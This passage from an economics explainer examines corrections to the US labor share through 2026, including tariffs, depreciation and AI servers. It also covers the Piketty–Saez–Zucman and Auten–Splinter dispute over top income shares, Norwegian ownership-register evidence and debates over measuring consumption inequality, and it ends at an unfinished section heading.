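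The BLS series shows the same pattern. Nonfarm businesses produce about three quarters of GDP, or $24 trillion a year. Customs duties in the first quarter of 2026 were $260 billion a year higher than in the third quarter of 2024, an increase equal to about 1 percent of that output. If businesses bore nearly all of these duties, subtracting the increase from output raises the first-quarter labor share from 54.0 to about 54.6 percent, level with 2024, but raises the second-quarter share from 53.4 to only about 53.9 percent. Prakken's finding seems right for the period he looked at, but his data end one quarter before the share dropped.

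### Removing depreciation

Depreciation has a much larger effect on the level of the labor share. DiSalvo and York's figures imply that it was about 16.6 percent of gross income in the second quarter of 2026. Subtracting depreciation and production taxes leaves 76.4 percent of gross income. Workers received 50.4 percent of gross income, which is 66.0 percent of that remainder.

Depreciation is unlikely to explain much of the recent fall, though. If it had also been 16.6 percent of gross income in 2024, workers' net share would have been 67.7 percent that year and would have fallen by 1.7 points since. For the net share not to have fallen, depreciation would have to have been about 15 percent in 2024 and jumped since, but it was already about 16 percent in 2019.

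DiSalvo and York get a somewhat higher net share, 68.3 percent, because they also subtract corporate income tax, which they argue never reaches a household. This makes the comparison uneven, because workers' pay is measured before income tax and includes the payroll taxes that employers pay, while owners' profits are measured after corporate income tax.

AI chips could make depreciation matter more when measuring the labor share. Suppose a cloud computing company with $100 million of value added pays its staff $50 million, spends $10 million replacing worn-out equipment and leaves $40 million for its owners. Its labor share is 50 percent gross and 55.6 percent net of depreciation (50 divided by 90). It then buys $80 million of AI servers that last four years, which adds $20 million a year to depreciation, and customers pay just enough extra to cover it. Value added rises to $120 million.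 The staff still get $50 million and the owners $40 million, so the gross labor share falls to 41.7 percent while the net share stays at 55.6 percent. In reality the owners would also want a return on the $80 million, which would lower the net share too, but by much less.

Net US imports of large computers, the trade category that includes AI servers, rose from about $50 billion a year through 2023 to an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026 (Roytburg 2026, *'I don't think there's a floor'*). If these servers last five years, a year of purchases at that rate adds $90 billion to annual depreciation. If their users earn just enough to cover this cost, the added depreciation lowers workers' share of gross domestic income by a little over 0.1 percentage points. After five years of such purchases, the effect would be about 0.7 points. Chips have probably had little effect on the labor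 share so far, but they could distort the gross share a good deal by 2030.

Buying imported servers doesn't lower the labor share, because GDP counts them as investment and then subtracts them as imports, leaving output unchanged. The servers lower the share later, as they earn revenue and wear out. If they earn less than they cost to replace, the owners bear the loss and the gross labor share falls by less than it would if the servers covered that cost.

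### How much goes to owners?

DiSalvo and York have good reason to object to headlines that treat everything outside the labor share as income for owners. In the second quarter of 2026, after-tax profits, interest and rent were nearly 17 percent of gross income. Adding everything that self-employed people and partners earned, including pay for their own work, brings the total to 24 percent, about half of the 47 percent that such headlines imply.

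They also object to how BLS estimates the pay of the self-employed, a method Elsby and his co-authors criticized as applied to earlier decades. DiSalvo and York estimate that the method implied that less than a fifth of business owners' income was a return on capital in 1990, and that it implies about half is today. Some of the decline in the headline series since 1990 therefore comes from this method.

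DiSalvo and York's claim that the labor share has made a "round trip" is less convincing. Employees' pay rose from about 69 percent of net income just after the Second World War to roughly 75 percent in the 1970s and has since fallen back to 68.3 percent. But in the 1940s another 18 percent of net income went to farmers, shopkeepers and other business owners, compared with 9.1 percent today, and DiSalvo and York say that such income is mostly pay for work. If all of it is counted as labor income, the labor share was about 87 percent in the late 1940s, 83 percent in 2000 and 77 percent in 2026. It has fallen by almost 10 points, more than half of them since 2000.

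*The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (Long 2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, makes a different argument. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries grew by 68 percent, rental income by 92 percent, taxes on production and imports by 87 percent and after-tax corporate profits by 113 percent. But the dividends and interest that companies paid out grew by only 52 percent, because companies kept most of their extra profit. Long concludes that the gains have not been flowing to shareholders.

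This shows that shareholders haven't received the money as cash. They still own it, and it is more likely to appear in wealth statistics than in household income. The figures for rent and taxes are better evidence for Long's general point that a fall in the labor share doesn't mean an equal rise in profits.

### What survives the corrections

Jared Bernstein, who discussed the corrections in his newsletter econjared in August 2026, thinks the decline is real and unlikely to reverse. He accepts one correction, for business owners who relabel their pay as profit, which leaves about two thirds of the decline. He also points out that before 2000 the labor share usually rose when unemployment was low, because workers could bargain for more. This time it has fallen while unemployment was low, so the business cycle doesn't obviously explain the decline.

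Barr similarly said in his speech that the labor share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War, began to fall in 2001, fell faster after the pandemic and dropped steeply over the past year. Changes in how statisticians assign income to labor and capital explain part of the decline, he said, but a downward trend remains. He listed three explanations from the research: technology that reduces demand for workers, industries dominated by fewer companies, and weaker bargaining power.

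Bernstein and Prakken disagree less than it seems. Bernstein mostly describes a decline over several decades, which Prakken accepts. Prakken describes the three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, when tariffs caused much of the fall in the labor share. Bernstein's correction for relabeled pay doesn't change that. They can't yet settle what happened in 2026.

Even a small change in the labor share involves a lot of money. Platypus Economics estimates that one percentage point of national income is about $300 billion a year, or nearly $2,000 per worker.

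### Prices, productivity and AI

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, productivity should be growing much faster than pay. Readers can check this with Bernstein's rule (pay growth minus inflation minus productivity growth), since BLS publishes all three figures.

| Percent change | Hourly pay | Productivity | Prices businesses receive | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
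| 2025 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Year to third quarter 2026 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 4.1 | −1.6 |

Productivity grew fastest in 2024, when the labor share hardly changed. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity grew by 2.1 percent, slightly below its average since 1947, and the labor share fell by 1.6 percent. That fall coincided with a change in inflation.

Much of this inflation came from oil. In the second quarter of 2026, consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 5.3 percent, or 3.6 percent without food and energy, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026). The prices businesses receive rose at a 7.0 percent rate, while their labor costs per unit of output rose only 1.9 percent. When the price of oil jumps, producers' revenue rises immediately, but wages adjust slowly if at all. If the labor share falls for this reason, it may recover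 when prices settle.

Tariffs may also have lowered the labor share in a way that Prakken's correction, which takes production taxes out of the denominator, would not fix. Corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion in the second quarter, after rising by $74.4 billion in the first. Common Dreams reported that companies were receiving refunds for tariffs that the Supreme Court had ruled illegal. If the accounts include those refunds in second-quarter profits, some of the jump is a one-time payment from the government to owners.

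The third quarter fits an AI explanation somewhat better. The labor share fell because output per hour grew faster than pay after inflation. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent and hourly pay at 2.9 percent, while price growth fell back to 2.0 percent. Corporate earnings were 23 percent higher than a year before and reached 13.37 percent of GDP (EconoTimes, *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP*, 2026). Still, this is one quarter of preliminary data, and productivity grew even faster in the third quarter of 2025.

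Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind the gap between pay and profits largely predate the AI boom. Roytburg reports that Daco attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and tighter hiring after companies overhired following the pandemic. Daco thinks AI has so far mostly concentrated gains in fewer firms. This doesn't reassure him, because he sees no reason for the labor share to stop falling at 50 percent.

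The timing gives Daco some support. DiSalvo and York found that the largest jump in capital's share of net income since 2000 came in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT. Michael Feroli of JPMorgan, whom Phillips quotes, found that the rate of return on capital at nonfinancial companies rose around the pandemic and was still high in early 2026. But productivity has grown 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle, and AI could have contributed to the more recent growth.

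The BLS labor share fell by about 1.5 points between 2024 and the third quarter of 2026. Higher tariffs probably account for about half a point, if duties stayed near their second-quarter level. The remaining point includes the effects of oil prices, any tariff refunds, the share's continuing long decline and AI, and the aggregate series doesn't show how much each contributed. AI's effect could be larger than one point, because something else, such as very high pay for AI engineers, may have pushed the share up at the same time.

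The series also can't separate two ways AI might lower it. A company that replaces its customer service staff with AI reduces the labor share, and so does a chip maker whose profits soar because other companies are buying its chips. The second can happen before AI has replaced any workers.

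## Why do estimates of income inequality disagree?

A falling labor share doesn't show which households are gaining. That takes data on household income, where the disagreements are larger. In one well-known set of estimates, the richest 1 percent's share of US income after taxes and government benefits rose from 9 percent in 1960 to 15 percent in 2019. In another, it rose from 8 to 9 percent. Gale, Sabelhaus and Thorpe note in a primer for the Tax Policy Center, a research group, that both teams set out to divide the same total, national income. The teams disagree mostly about who receives the income that never appears on a personal tax return, such as the profits companies keep. AI could greatly increase that kind of income.

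### What each source counts

Economists often define a person's income as what she consumes plus the change in her wealth over the year. This is called Haig–Simons income, and it includes gains on shares she hasn't sold. Clarke and Kopczuk (2025) argue in *Measuring Income and Income Inequality* that no statistic measures it fully, and that none could without controversial choices, such as how to value public services. Each of the main US sources covers a different part of Haig–Simons income.

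The Census Bureau's measure, money income, comes from a yearly household survey and covers cash received before tax, including pensions and cash benefits. It leaves out capital gains and employer-paid health insurance. Tax returns include realized gains and cover the very rich much better than surveys do, but they leave out income the law exempts. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) combines tax returns with the Census survey, adds health insurance and in-kind benefits, and reports income before and after federal taxes. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) divides personal income from the national accounts among households. Its measure includes the rental value of owner-occupied homes and benefits such as Medicare, but no capital gains or retained earnings. The Survey of Consumer Finances (SCF) is based on interviews with families and includes realized gains.

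Suppose a company founder has a salary of $200,000, health insurance worth $25,000 and a paid-off house with a net rental value of $40,000. Her share of the profits her company keeps is $2 million a year. In one year she also sells some old shares at a gain of $500,000. The table shows, in thousands of dollars, what each source would count as her income, ignoring payroll and corporate taxes.

| Source | Whom it ranks | Usual delay | Year she sells | Year she doesn't |
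|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census money income | Households | 9 months | 200 | 200 |
| Tax returns | Tax units (people filing together) | About 2 years | 700 | 200 |
| CBO | Households, adjusted for size | About 3 years | 725 | 225 |
| BEA | Households, adjusted for size | About 1 year | 265 | 265 |
| SCF | Families | Almost 2 years, every third year | 700 | 200 |
| Academic series that divide national income | Adults or tax units | Several years | 2,265 | 2,265 |

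None of the five official sources counts the $2 million. The sale more than triples her income on her tax return, although she only exchanged shares for cash.

Estimates also differ because they group people into different units. An unmarried couple who live together and earn $60,000 each are one household with $120,000 in the Census figures but two tax units with $60,000 each in the tax data.

### The dispute over the top 1 percent

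Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman published estimates of how US national income is divided in 2018 and have updated them since. Gerald Auten and David Splinter reached very different results in *Income Inequality in the United States* (2024). They argue that tax returns alone give a biased picture because of changes in tax law, social changes and missing income. They find that top income shares before tax are lower and have risen less since 1980 than other studies of tax data suggest.

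Both teams agree on the tax return data. The top 1 percent's share of reported income, excluding capital gains, rose from 8.0 percent in 1979 to 17.6 percent in 2019. But reported income was only 58 percent of national income in 2019, and each team had to decide who received the other 42 percent.

The most detailed account of the differences, *Income Inequality in the United States* by Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026), comes from one side of the dispute. It is a comment with the same main title as the paper it criticizes. Piketty and colleagues put the difference between the two before-tax rises from 1979 to 2019 at 3.8 points. The before-tax rises below come from rounded figures reported in 2025 by City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute.

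| Top 1 percent's share of national income | Piketty, Saez and Zucman | Auten and Splinter |
|---|---|---|
| Before tax, 2019 | 19.0% | 13.8% |
| Rise from the 1970s to the 2010s | About 8 points | About 5 points |
| After tax and transfers, 2019 | 15.1% | 8.8% |
| Rise since 1979 | 6.6 points | 1.4 points |

The comment breaks the gap down by type of income. For each type, the effect on the top 1 percent's share is

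gap = size of the income type × (share Piketty and colleagues give the top 1 percent − share Auten and Splinter give it)

with the size measured as a fraction of national income. Eight types account for about three quarters of the difference.

| Type of income | Size in 2019 (% of national income) | To top 1%, Piketty and colleagues | To top 1%, Auten and Splinter | Gap in 2019 (points) | Gap in rise since 1979 (points) |
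|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnerships' excess depreciation | 2.2 | 64.9% | 11.4% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Untaxed income of S corporations | 1.7 | 55.8% | 28.2% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tax evasion | 4.6 | 28.3% | 11.4% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Earnings of pension funds | 6.7 | 10.3% | 6.3% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Other corporations' retained earnings | 3.1 | 33.2% | 28.2% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Sales taxes, excises and tariffs | 6.6 | 19.0% | 6.8% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
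| Government consumption (after-tax series only) | 15.7 | 15.1% | 5.8% | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Government deficit (after-tax series only) | −3.6 | 15.1% | 18.1% | 0.1 | 0.2 |

### Business profits that tax law exempts

The largest item arises because tax law lets businesses write off investments faster than they wear out. Suppose a partnership earns $10 million and spends it all on a pipeline. If it can deduct the whole cost in the first year, its taxable income is zero. The national accounts spread the cost over the pipeline's 40-year life, so they deduct $250,000 each year and record an income of $9.75 million in the first. Anyone estimating how national income is distributed has to assign that $9.75 million to someone.

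US partnerships deducted $589 billion of depreciation in 2019, while BEA estimated their true depreciation at $178 billion. The $411 billion difference is the excess depreciation in the table. This excess was close to zero in 1980.

Auten and Splinter took BEA's published total for excess depreciation, which combines partnerships and sole proprietorships, and divided it in proportion to the depreciation shown on personal tax returns. Partnerships account for only 5 percent of the depreciation on those returns, so this method assigned most of the total to sole proprietors, who include ride-share drivers and small shopkeepers. But sole proprietors as a group had no excess depreciation, since their tax deductions were slightly smaller than BEA's estimate of their true depreciation.

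Piketty and colleagues instead assume the partnership losses people report exist only on paper. They first cancel those losses, then divide what remains in proportion to reported partnership profits. For example, Steve Ballmer, the former Microsoft chief executive, bought the Los Angeles Clippers basketball team for $2 billion in 2014 and reported about $700 million in losses over the next few years from writing off the team's intangible assets. Their method adds such losses back to the owner's income.

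This method could go wrong if the partnerships with large write-offs have different owners from the partnerships that report profits. Law firms make large profits but own little equipment, and some heavy-industry partnerships are joint ventures between listed companies, whose shares are more widely held. About 30 percent of partnership income also can't be traced directly to personal tax returns. Piketty and colleagues varied their assumptions on both points, and the top 1 percent's share of the excess depreciation stayed between 55 and 72 percent. Even the lowest figure is about five times Auten and Splinter's, so Piketty and colleagues have a much stronger case on this item.

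The untaxed profits of S corporations, the pass-through companies discussed earlier, raise a similar problem. Auten and Splinter assign these profits to the owners of ordinary corporations, who are less rich on average than S corporation owners because pension funds hold many ordinary corporate shares. The table probably overstates the effect of this choice on the top share, because BEA has since lowered its estimate of this income from 1.7 to 1.0 percent of national income. The lower estimate reduces the effect from 0.5 to 0.3 percentage points.

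### Evasion, pensions and family size

The dispute used to center on underreported income. Equitable Growth's *New research doesn't overturn consensus on rising U.S. income inequality* calls it the largest discrepancy between the two datasets. Piketty and colleagues think it looks that large because a comparison table in Auten and Splinter's paper puts tax evasion and legally exempt profits on the same line. Evasion alone explains only 5 percent of the difference in trend.

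Accounting for unreported income lowers Auten and Splinter's top share by 0.8 points in 2019. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of taxpayers and multiplies the evasion it finds by about three to allow for what auditors miss. Researchers disagree about who hides this undetected income. Auten and Splinter's method assigns more of it to lower earners than the IRS method does. Their critics reply that the random audits examine sole proprietors thoroughly but largely skip the income of partnerships and S corporations, where the rich earn much of their money.

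A newer paper co-written by Splinter, quoted in City Journal, finds that the poorest fifth fail to report tax at four times the rate of the top 1 percent. But even a low rate of evasion on very large incomes can account for a large share of the missing money.

Estimates differ on whether to count unfunded pensions when dividing up pension funds' investment earnings. Auten and Splinter assign part of these earnings to people with unfunded pensions, 93 percent of which belong to government workers. Piketty and colleagues object that a pension without assets earns nothing. Their original estimates also contained a mistake about retirement income, which Saez and Zucman corrected in 2020. Splinter replied that the correction was only partial, according to Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter responds to Saez and Zucman* (2020).

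Family size matters because marriage rates have fallen. If 1,000 married couples each file one return, the top 1 percent is the richest 10 couples. If 400 couples outside the top 10 then separate, there are 1,400 tax units and the top 1 percent is the richest 14. Its share of income rises even if nobody's income has changed.

Both teams correct for this. Piketty and colleagues rank individual adults and split each couple's income equally. Auten and Splinter define their groups by number of people and rank tax units by income divided by the square root of family size. They then add up the families' actual incomes, not the adjusted ones. A single person with $500,000 therefore ranks above a family of four with $800,000, whose adjusted income is $400,000. Ranking this way tends to lower the measured top share, but in Auten and Splinter's own comparison, the net effect of all their choices about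 units is about zero.

### Taxes and public services

The remaining differences come from definitions, so better data would not resolve them. National income includes sales taxes and tariffs, which no worker or owner receives. Piketty and colleagues account for them by raising everyone's pretax income by the same percentage, which leaves inequality unchanged. Auten and Splinter add them to the pretax income of the people who buy the taxed goods. Under this method, a retiree whose only income is government benefits has positive pretax income because she pays sales tax. The recent rise in tariffs, which lowered the labor share, therefore also lowers pretax inequality in Auten and Splinter's estimates.

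Government consumption, which covers defense, police, schools and roads, makes up almost 16 percent of national income. Auten and Splinter give half of it to people in equal amounts, about $4,500 each in 2019, and the other half in proportion to after-tax income. Piketty and colleagues divide all of it in proportion to after-tax income. Equal amounts seem reasonable for schooling, at least per child, but either rule is much harder to justify for defense. Schooling is about 30 percent of government consumption, and much of the rest has no obvious recipient.

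The two teams also treat the deficit differently. Auten and Splinter subtract it from people's incomes as if it were an extra federal tax, which falls mostly on the rich. Piketty and colleagues spread it in proportion to income, arguing that nobody knows yet who will pay off the debt.

### The replies since 2023

In a reply quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023), Auten and Splinter describe their approach as fundamentally driven by data. They write that alternative assumptions have little effect on the top 1 percent's share and that their finding of a fairly flat after-tax share is robust. They also mention new adjustments for depreciation, which Piketty and colleagues later attacked.

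In *Income Inequality in the United States*, an earlier version of their comment, Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2024) called Auten and Splinter's treatment of partnerships an error. They wrote that changing this and other assumptions made Auten and Splinter's estimates similar to their own in level and trend. They are more careful in the August 2026 version, where they attribute three quarters of the gap to the eight items. With all eight changed, Auten and Splinter's after-tax share rises by 5.3 points since 1979 instead of 1.4, compared with 6.6 in Piketty and colleagues' own series. They also concede that researchers can legitimately disagree about how to treat retained earnings in ordinary corporations.

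Auten and Splinter extended their series in 2025. City Journal reports that the top share of after-tax income in their series was about 9 percent in the 1960s, about 7 percent at its low point in the 1970s and 10 percent in the early 2020s. The share therefore rose about 1 point from the 1960s, or about 3 points from the 1970s low. Auten and Splinter do not appear to have published a reply to the August 2026 comment.

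Tax rates, like top income shares, depend on what counts as income, and in 2025 researchers disagreed about them too. Saez, Zucman and two co-authors estimated the tax rate of the 400 richest Americans. Splinter adjusted their figures, partly because wealthy families spread their income over several tax returns. Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter on how much tax billionaires pay* (2025) quotes his result that the 400 pay a rate 13 percentage points above the overall average.

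Kopczuk told The Economist, in *Why economists are at war over inequality*, that the papers together give "(wide) bounds" for the truth. Changing only the two items on business profits, where the evidence is strongest, would narrow the bounds somewhat. It would raise Auten and Splinter's estimate of the increase in the top 1 percent's after-tax share from 1.4 points to about 3, still less than half of Piketty and colleagues' figure. Both teams agree that the top 1 percent's share of pre-tax income has risen a good deal.

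### Why average income fell while profits rose

The Federal Reserve released the newest official evidence, the 2025 SCF, on October 9, 2026, and concluded that income inequality had fallen slightly. After inflation, median family income was 7 percent higher than in the 2022 survey, and mean family income was 6 percent lower. The Federal Reserve found modest gains among families with low incomes or little wealth and declines among those at the top. The gains in median income were broad and especially strong among the oldest families, but median and mean income both fell for Black and Asian families.

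The survey covers the year before the interview, so it compares 2024 with 2021. Most of the recent jump in profits came later, so these results don't conflict with the rapidly rising profits of 2026.

Realized gains probably explain part of the fall in the mean. Stock prices rose strongly in 2021 and many wealthy families sold, so the comparison starts from an unusually high point. A few families can change the mean a lot. Suppose 99 families each have an income of $80,000 and one has an income of $3 million, much of it from selling stock. Three years later, the 99 families' incomes are 7 percent higher, while the rich family sells less stock and its income is $1.8 million. The median has risen by 7 percent and the mean has fallen by 6 percent, as in the survey. The rich family's share of all income has dropped from 27 to 18 percent, yet it may be wealthier than before because it still owns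 the stock it didn't sell.

The income data would exclude retained earnings even if the survey covered 2026, because families report only the income they receive. The survey's wealth data reflect some of these profits through the value of shares.

### What Norway's registers show

US researchers have to guess who owns retained earnings because the country has no complete register of shareholders. Norway has one, which lets researchers link every company to its owners' tax records. *Accounting for Business Income in Measuring Top Income Shares* (Alstadsæter, Jacob and colleagues, 2016, revised December 2025) uses these records to count profits as income in the year a company earns them.

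They followed ownership through up to ten layers of companies. If a woman owns 10 percent of firm B directly, and also half of firm A, which owns 30 percent of firm B, her total stake in firm B is 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 25 percent. They credit her with 25 percent of the profits firm B keeps, plus any dividends that reach her personally. They leave out dividends paid between companies to avoid counting the same money twice.

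Estimates of top income shares can depend on whether they count the profits that owners keep in their companies. Norway introduced a 28 percent tax on dividends paid to individuals in 2006. The government had announced the tax in advance, so owners paid themselves as much as they could in 2005 and then kept profits in their companies. On personal tax returns, the top 1 percent's share of income, without capital gains, fell from almost 14 percent in 2005 to under 7 percent in 2006 and stayed low for the rest of the decade. When Alstadsæter and colleagues assigned companies' profits to their owners, the share varied between 8 and 17 percent over the whole period, mostly with the business cycle.

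The two measures also identify different people as rich. Before the reform, almost 80 percent of the top 0.1 percent by profits earned were also in the top 0.1 percent on tax returns. Afterward, fewer than half were.

Aaberge, Francesconi and colleagues (2025), in *How Business Income Measures Affect Income Inequality and the Tax Burden*, found similar results with a different measure and data up to 2018. After 2006, the top 1 percent's share of income was between 15 and 22 percent by their measure, nearly twice the official figure and similar to US levels. The Gini coefficient was about 40 percent higher on average, so the gap extends beyond the very top. In 2018 the average income of the top 1 percent was 8.3 million kroner by their measure and 3.8 million by the official one, and business income accounted for the entire difference. About half of the gap between their top shares and the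 official ones came from companies that people owned through other companies.

Using Norwegian data, Alstadsæter and colleagues found that the common method of dividing retained earnings in proportion to dividends performs poorly and understates top shares. In the American dispute, Auten and Splinter divide three quarters of the retained earnings on directly held shares this way. Piketty and colleagues also use dividends, but give them half the weight and adjust the very top to match the *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans. They estimate that Jeff Bezos, Warren Buffett, Mark Zuckerberg and the two founders of Google had a combined share of about $16 billion in their companies' 2019 profits. Auten and Splinter's method gives these five men almost none of it, because their companies paid no dividends and they sold few shares.

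On the other hand, the Norwegian results suggest that US tax data exaggerate the rise in inequality since the 1980s. After 1986, businesses moved to pass-through status, so their profits appeared immediately on their owners' tax returns. Before then, more of those profits stayed inside corporations and out of the figures. Alstadsæter and colleagues think measured top income shares before 1986 were probably too low for this reason. Both American teams try to correct for this by adding retained earnings, but their success depends on the same guesses about ownership.

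### What this means for profits from AI

Retained profits can stay out of household income data for decades. *Personal Holding Companies, Tax Progressivity, and Inequality* (Ring, Seim and Zucman, 2026) follows companies and their owners in Norway and Sweden for two decades. Moderately wealthy people eventually paid out 50 to 60 percent of the profits they had kept in companies, while the richest 0.0005 percent, roughly the countries' dollar billionaires, paid out 15 to 20 percent. When income kept in personal holding companies, which exist mainly to own investments, is counted, the top 1 percent's share of income in Sweden rises from about 7 percent in the early 2000s to 12 percent in 2020. Counting this income also removes nearly half of the difference between Sweden and the United States in how much that share rose after 1980.

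The US has penalized personal holding companies since the 1930s, so this route is less useful to Americans. But an American founder can leave profits in the operating company. She can also hold her shares until she dies, in which case the gain may never be taxed as income.

Suppose a founder owns 20 percent of an AI company that makes $1 billion in profit and pays no dividends. If her salary is $300,000, the Census Bureau, the IRS and the SCF would record roughly that amount as her income. A series that divides up national income should attribute her $200 million share of the profit to her, but if it uses dividends to allocate retained profits, it will attribute that money to shareholders of other companies.

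Now suppose the company makes no profit, but investors raise its value from $10 billion to $30 billion. The founder's wealth grows by $4 billion, but even the national income series wouldn't include this gain. National income measures what the economy produces in a year, so Splinter argues, in a comment summarized by TaxProf Blog, that gains in asset prices don't belong in it. Piketty and colleagues also leave them out. Many AI companies have risen sharply in value long before making a profit, so the first large gains from AI may not appear in any income series until owners sell.

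When owners sell assets, taxes may affect the timing more than AI does. If Congress announced a higher capital gains tax for the following year, owners would have a strong reason to sell before it took effect, and the top 1 percent's share of income would jump and then drop, as it did in Norway.

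## What does consumption inequality show that income does not?

Most income statistics cover a single year, which can be misleading. A founder whose income more than triples in the year she sells shares probably doesn't triple her spending. Saving or borrowing to keep spending steadier than income is called consumption smoothing. The better households can do this, the more their consumption depends on what they expect to have over many years.

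### Temporary and permanent losses

Suppose two workers each earn $60,000 a year, spend all of it and have 30 years ahead of them, with no interest or taxes. One loses half her income in year 1. If her pay recovers in year 2, she can borrow $29,000, spread the loss over 30 years and spend only $1,000 a year less than before. If it never recovers, she has to live on $30,000 a year. The table gives her income and consumption in thousands of dollars, and the Gini coefficients for the two workers.

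| Case | Her income | Her consumption | Income Gini | Consumption Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off loss, year 1 | 30 | 59 | 0.17 | 0.004 |
| One-off loss, year 2 | 60 | 59 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Permanent loss, year 1 | 30 | 30 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Permanent loss, year 2 | 30 | 30 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The income Gini in year 1 is 0.17 whether a worker has one bad year or loses earnings permanently. The consumption Gini differs between the two cases, provided the worker knows which one she is facing.

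Real households often can't keep their spending steady when their income falls. Someone with no savings and no credit has to cut spending immediately after losing a job, even if a new one starts in two months. Consumption data miss some differences that income data capture. A family that pays its bills with a credit card looks as well off as one that pays them from wages, and a billionaire who lives modestly can look no richer than a doctor.

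### Has consumption inequality risen as much as income inequality?

Economists have argued about this for more than two decades, mostly using the same source, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' Consumer Expenditure Survey. Krueger and Perri (2006), in *Does Income Inequality Lead to Consumption Inequality?*, found that consumption inequality had risen much less than income inequality. The 2005 working-paper version counted after-tax pay and government transfers as income. For homes and cars, it used the estimated value of a year's use instead of what families paid. Between 1980 and 2003, the Gini rose from about 0.30 to 0.37 for income and from 0.23 to 0.26 for consumption. The 90–10 ratio rose from about 4.2 to over 6 for income and from 2.6 to about 2.9 for consumption.

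Income inequality and consumption inequality diverged mainly among people with similar characteristics, such as education, sex and race. Within these groups, income inequality rose a lot while consumption inequality rose little. Between groups, such as college graduates and everyone else, consumption inequality followed income inequality closely.

Krueger and Perri argue that credit markets adapted as incomes became more volatile. In their model, people who default on a loan lose access to future credit. People with unpredictable incomes value credit more, so they have more reason to repay, and lenders can safely lend them more. As a result, consumption inequality rises less than income inequality. The model slightly understated the rise in consumption inequality, while a standard model without this feedback somewhat overstated it.

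This evidence is weakened by the survey's failure to capture a growing share of what Americans spend. Excluding health care, reported spending fell from 86 percent of the national accounts figure in 1980–82 to 66 percent in 2008–10, according to the 2013 draft of Aguiar and Bils's *Has Consumption Inequality Mirrored Income Inequality?*, published in 2015. If everyone underreported by the same proportion, inequality ratios would still be right. But that would mean low-income households went from spending 123 percent of their income to 159 percent, which doesn't fit the savings they report in the same survey.

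Aguiar and Bils therefore looked at what people buy instead of how much they report in total. As households get richer, they spend more on entertainment relative to groceries. A family that forgets a third of all its purchases still reports the right ratio between the two. The ratio gives an estimate of the family's total spending:

change in total spending = change in (luxury / necessity) ÷ (luxury elasticity − necessity elasticity)

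The changes are in logarithms, so small ones are close to percentage changes. The elasticity is the percentage by which spending on a good rises when a household's total spending rises by 1 percent. The calculation below covers entertainment and food at home from 1980–82 to 2008–10.

1. The richest fifth's reported entertainment spending rose by 25 percent relative to food. Their estimates imply a difference in elasticities of about 1.4, so total spending rose by 25/1.4, or about 18 percent.
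2. Among the poorest fifth, entertainment fell by 40 percent relative to food, so total spending fell by about 29 percent.
3. The gap between the two groups therefore widened by 18 + 29 = 47 log points.

If the survey has become worse at recording entertainment, both estimates are too low by the same amount, and subtracting one from the other removes the error. An estimate based on two goods is noisy, so Aguiar and Bils repeated the exercise with 20 categories of spending. The table compares households between the 80th and 95th percentiles of income with those between the 5th and 20th.

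| Rise in inequality (percent) | 1980 to early 1990s | 1993–2007 | 2007–10 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After-tax income | 20 | 13 | About 0 | 33 |
| Spending as reported | 11 | 6 | −6 | 11 |
| Spending as corrected | 17 | 18 | −4 | Just over 30 |

In the corrected figures, consumption inequality rose almost as much as income inequality. The comparison leaves out the richest 5 percent, so it can't show how much the consumption gap between the very rich and everyone else has grown.

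Meyer and Sullivan (2023), in *Consumption and Income Inequality in the United States since the 1960s*, found that consumption inequality rose only a little over five decades in which income inequality rose. They measured consumption using only the kinds of spending that households report at a high and stable rate relative to the national accounts. They suspect that worsening income data explain part of the difference at the bottom of the distribution.

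How often people shop can also distort the figures. Suppose every household uses $100 of groceries and cleaning supplies every two weeks and shops that often. A two-week spending diary records $100 for each household, and the Gini is 0. If they all switch to a warehouse store and spend $200 every four weeks, half the diaries record $200 and the other half nothing. The Gini rises to 0.5, although nobody's consumption has changed. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Koustas (2021), in *Consumption Inequality and the Frequency of Purchases*, linked spending records to warehouse store openings and concluded that this effect accounts for most of the recently documented rise in spending inequality since the 1980s.

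This effect should matter most for estimates that use diaries. Krueger and Perri cite one such estimate by Attanasio and co-authors, who combined diaries with interviews and found that inequality in nondurable consumption rose by 4.6 percent between 1986 and 2000, compared with 2.5 percent from interviews alone. The effect is less likely to explain Aguiar and Bils's result, because their interviews cover three months at a time.

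### Who forgets what?

Which of these results to believe depends largely on what we assume about errors in the survey. Krueger and Perri's figures are right if underreporting has grown equally among rich and poor. Aguiar and Bils allow underreporting to differ by income group and by type of good, but not by combinations of the two. Their method would understate the rise in inequality if the rich increasingly failed to report luxuries and the poor increasingly failed to report necessities, and overstate it if the reverse were true. Meyer and Sullivan assume that spending on well-recorded goods moves in line with other spending, so their measure will miss some of the rise if the rich have put their extra money into things that surveys record badly.

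Aguiar and Bils have the best argument against trusting reported spending, since it is hard to see how poor households could have financed spending 59 percent above their income. But that calculation uses reported income. If poor families increasingly leave out benefits or informal earnings, as Meyer and Sullivan's remark about income data suggests, some of the apparent overspending is really unreported income. The evidence therefore supports a rise in consumption inequality since 1980 anywhere from small to about as large as the rise in income inequality.

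### Do the top 10 percent account for nearly half of US spending?

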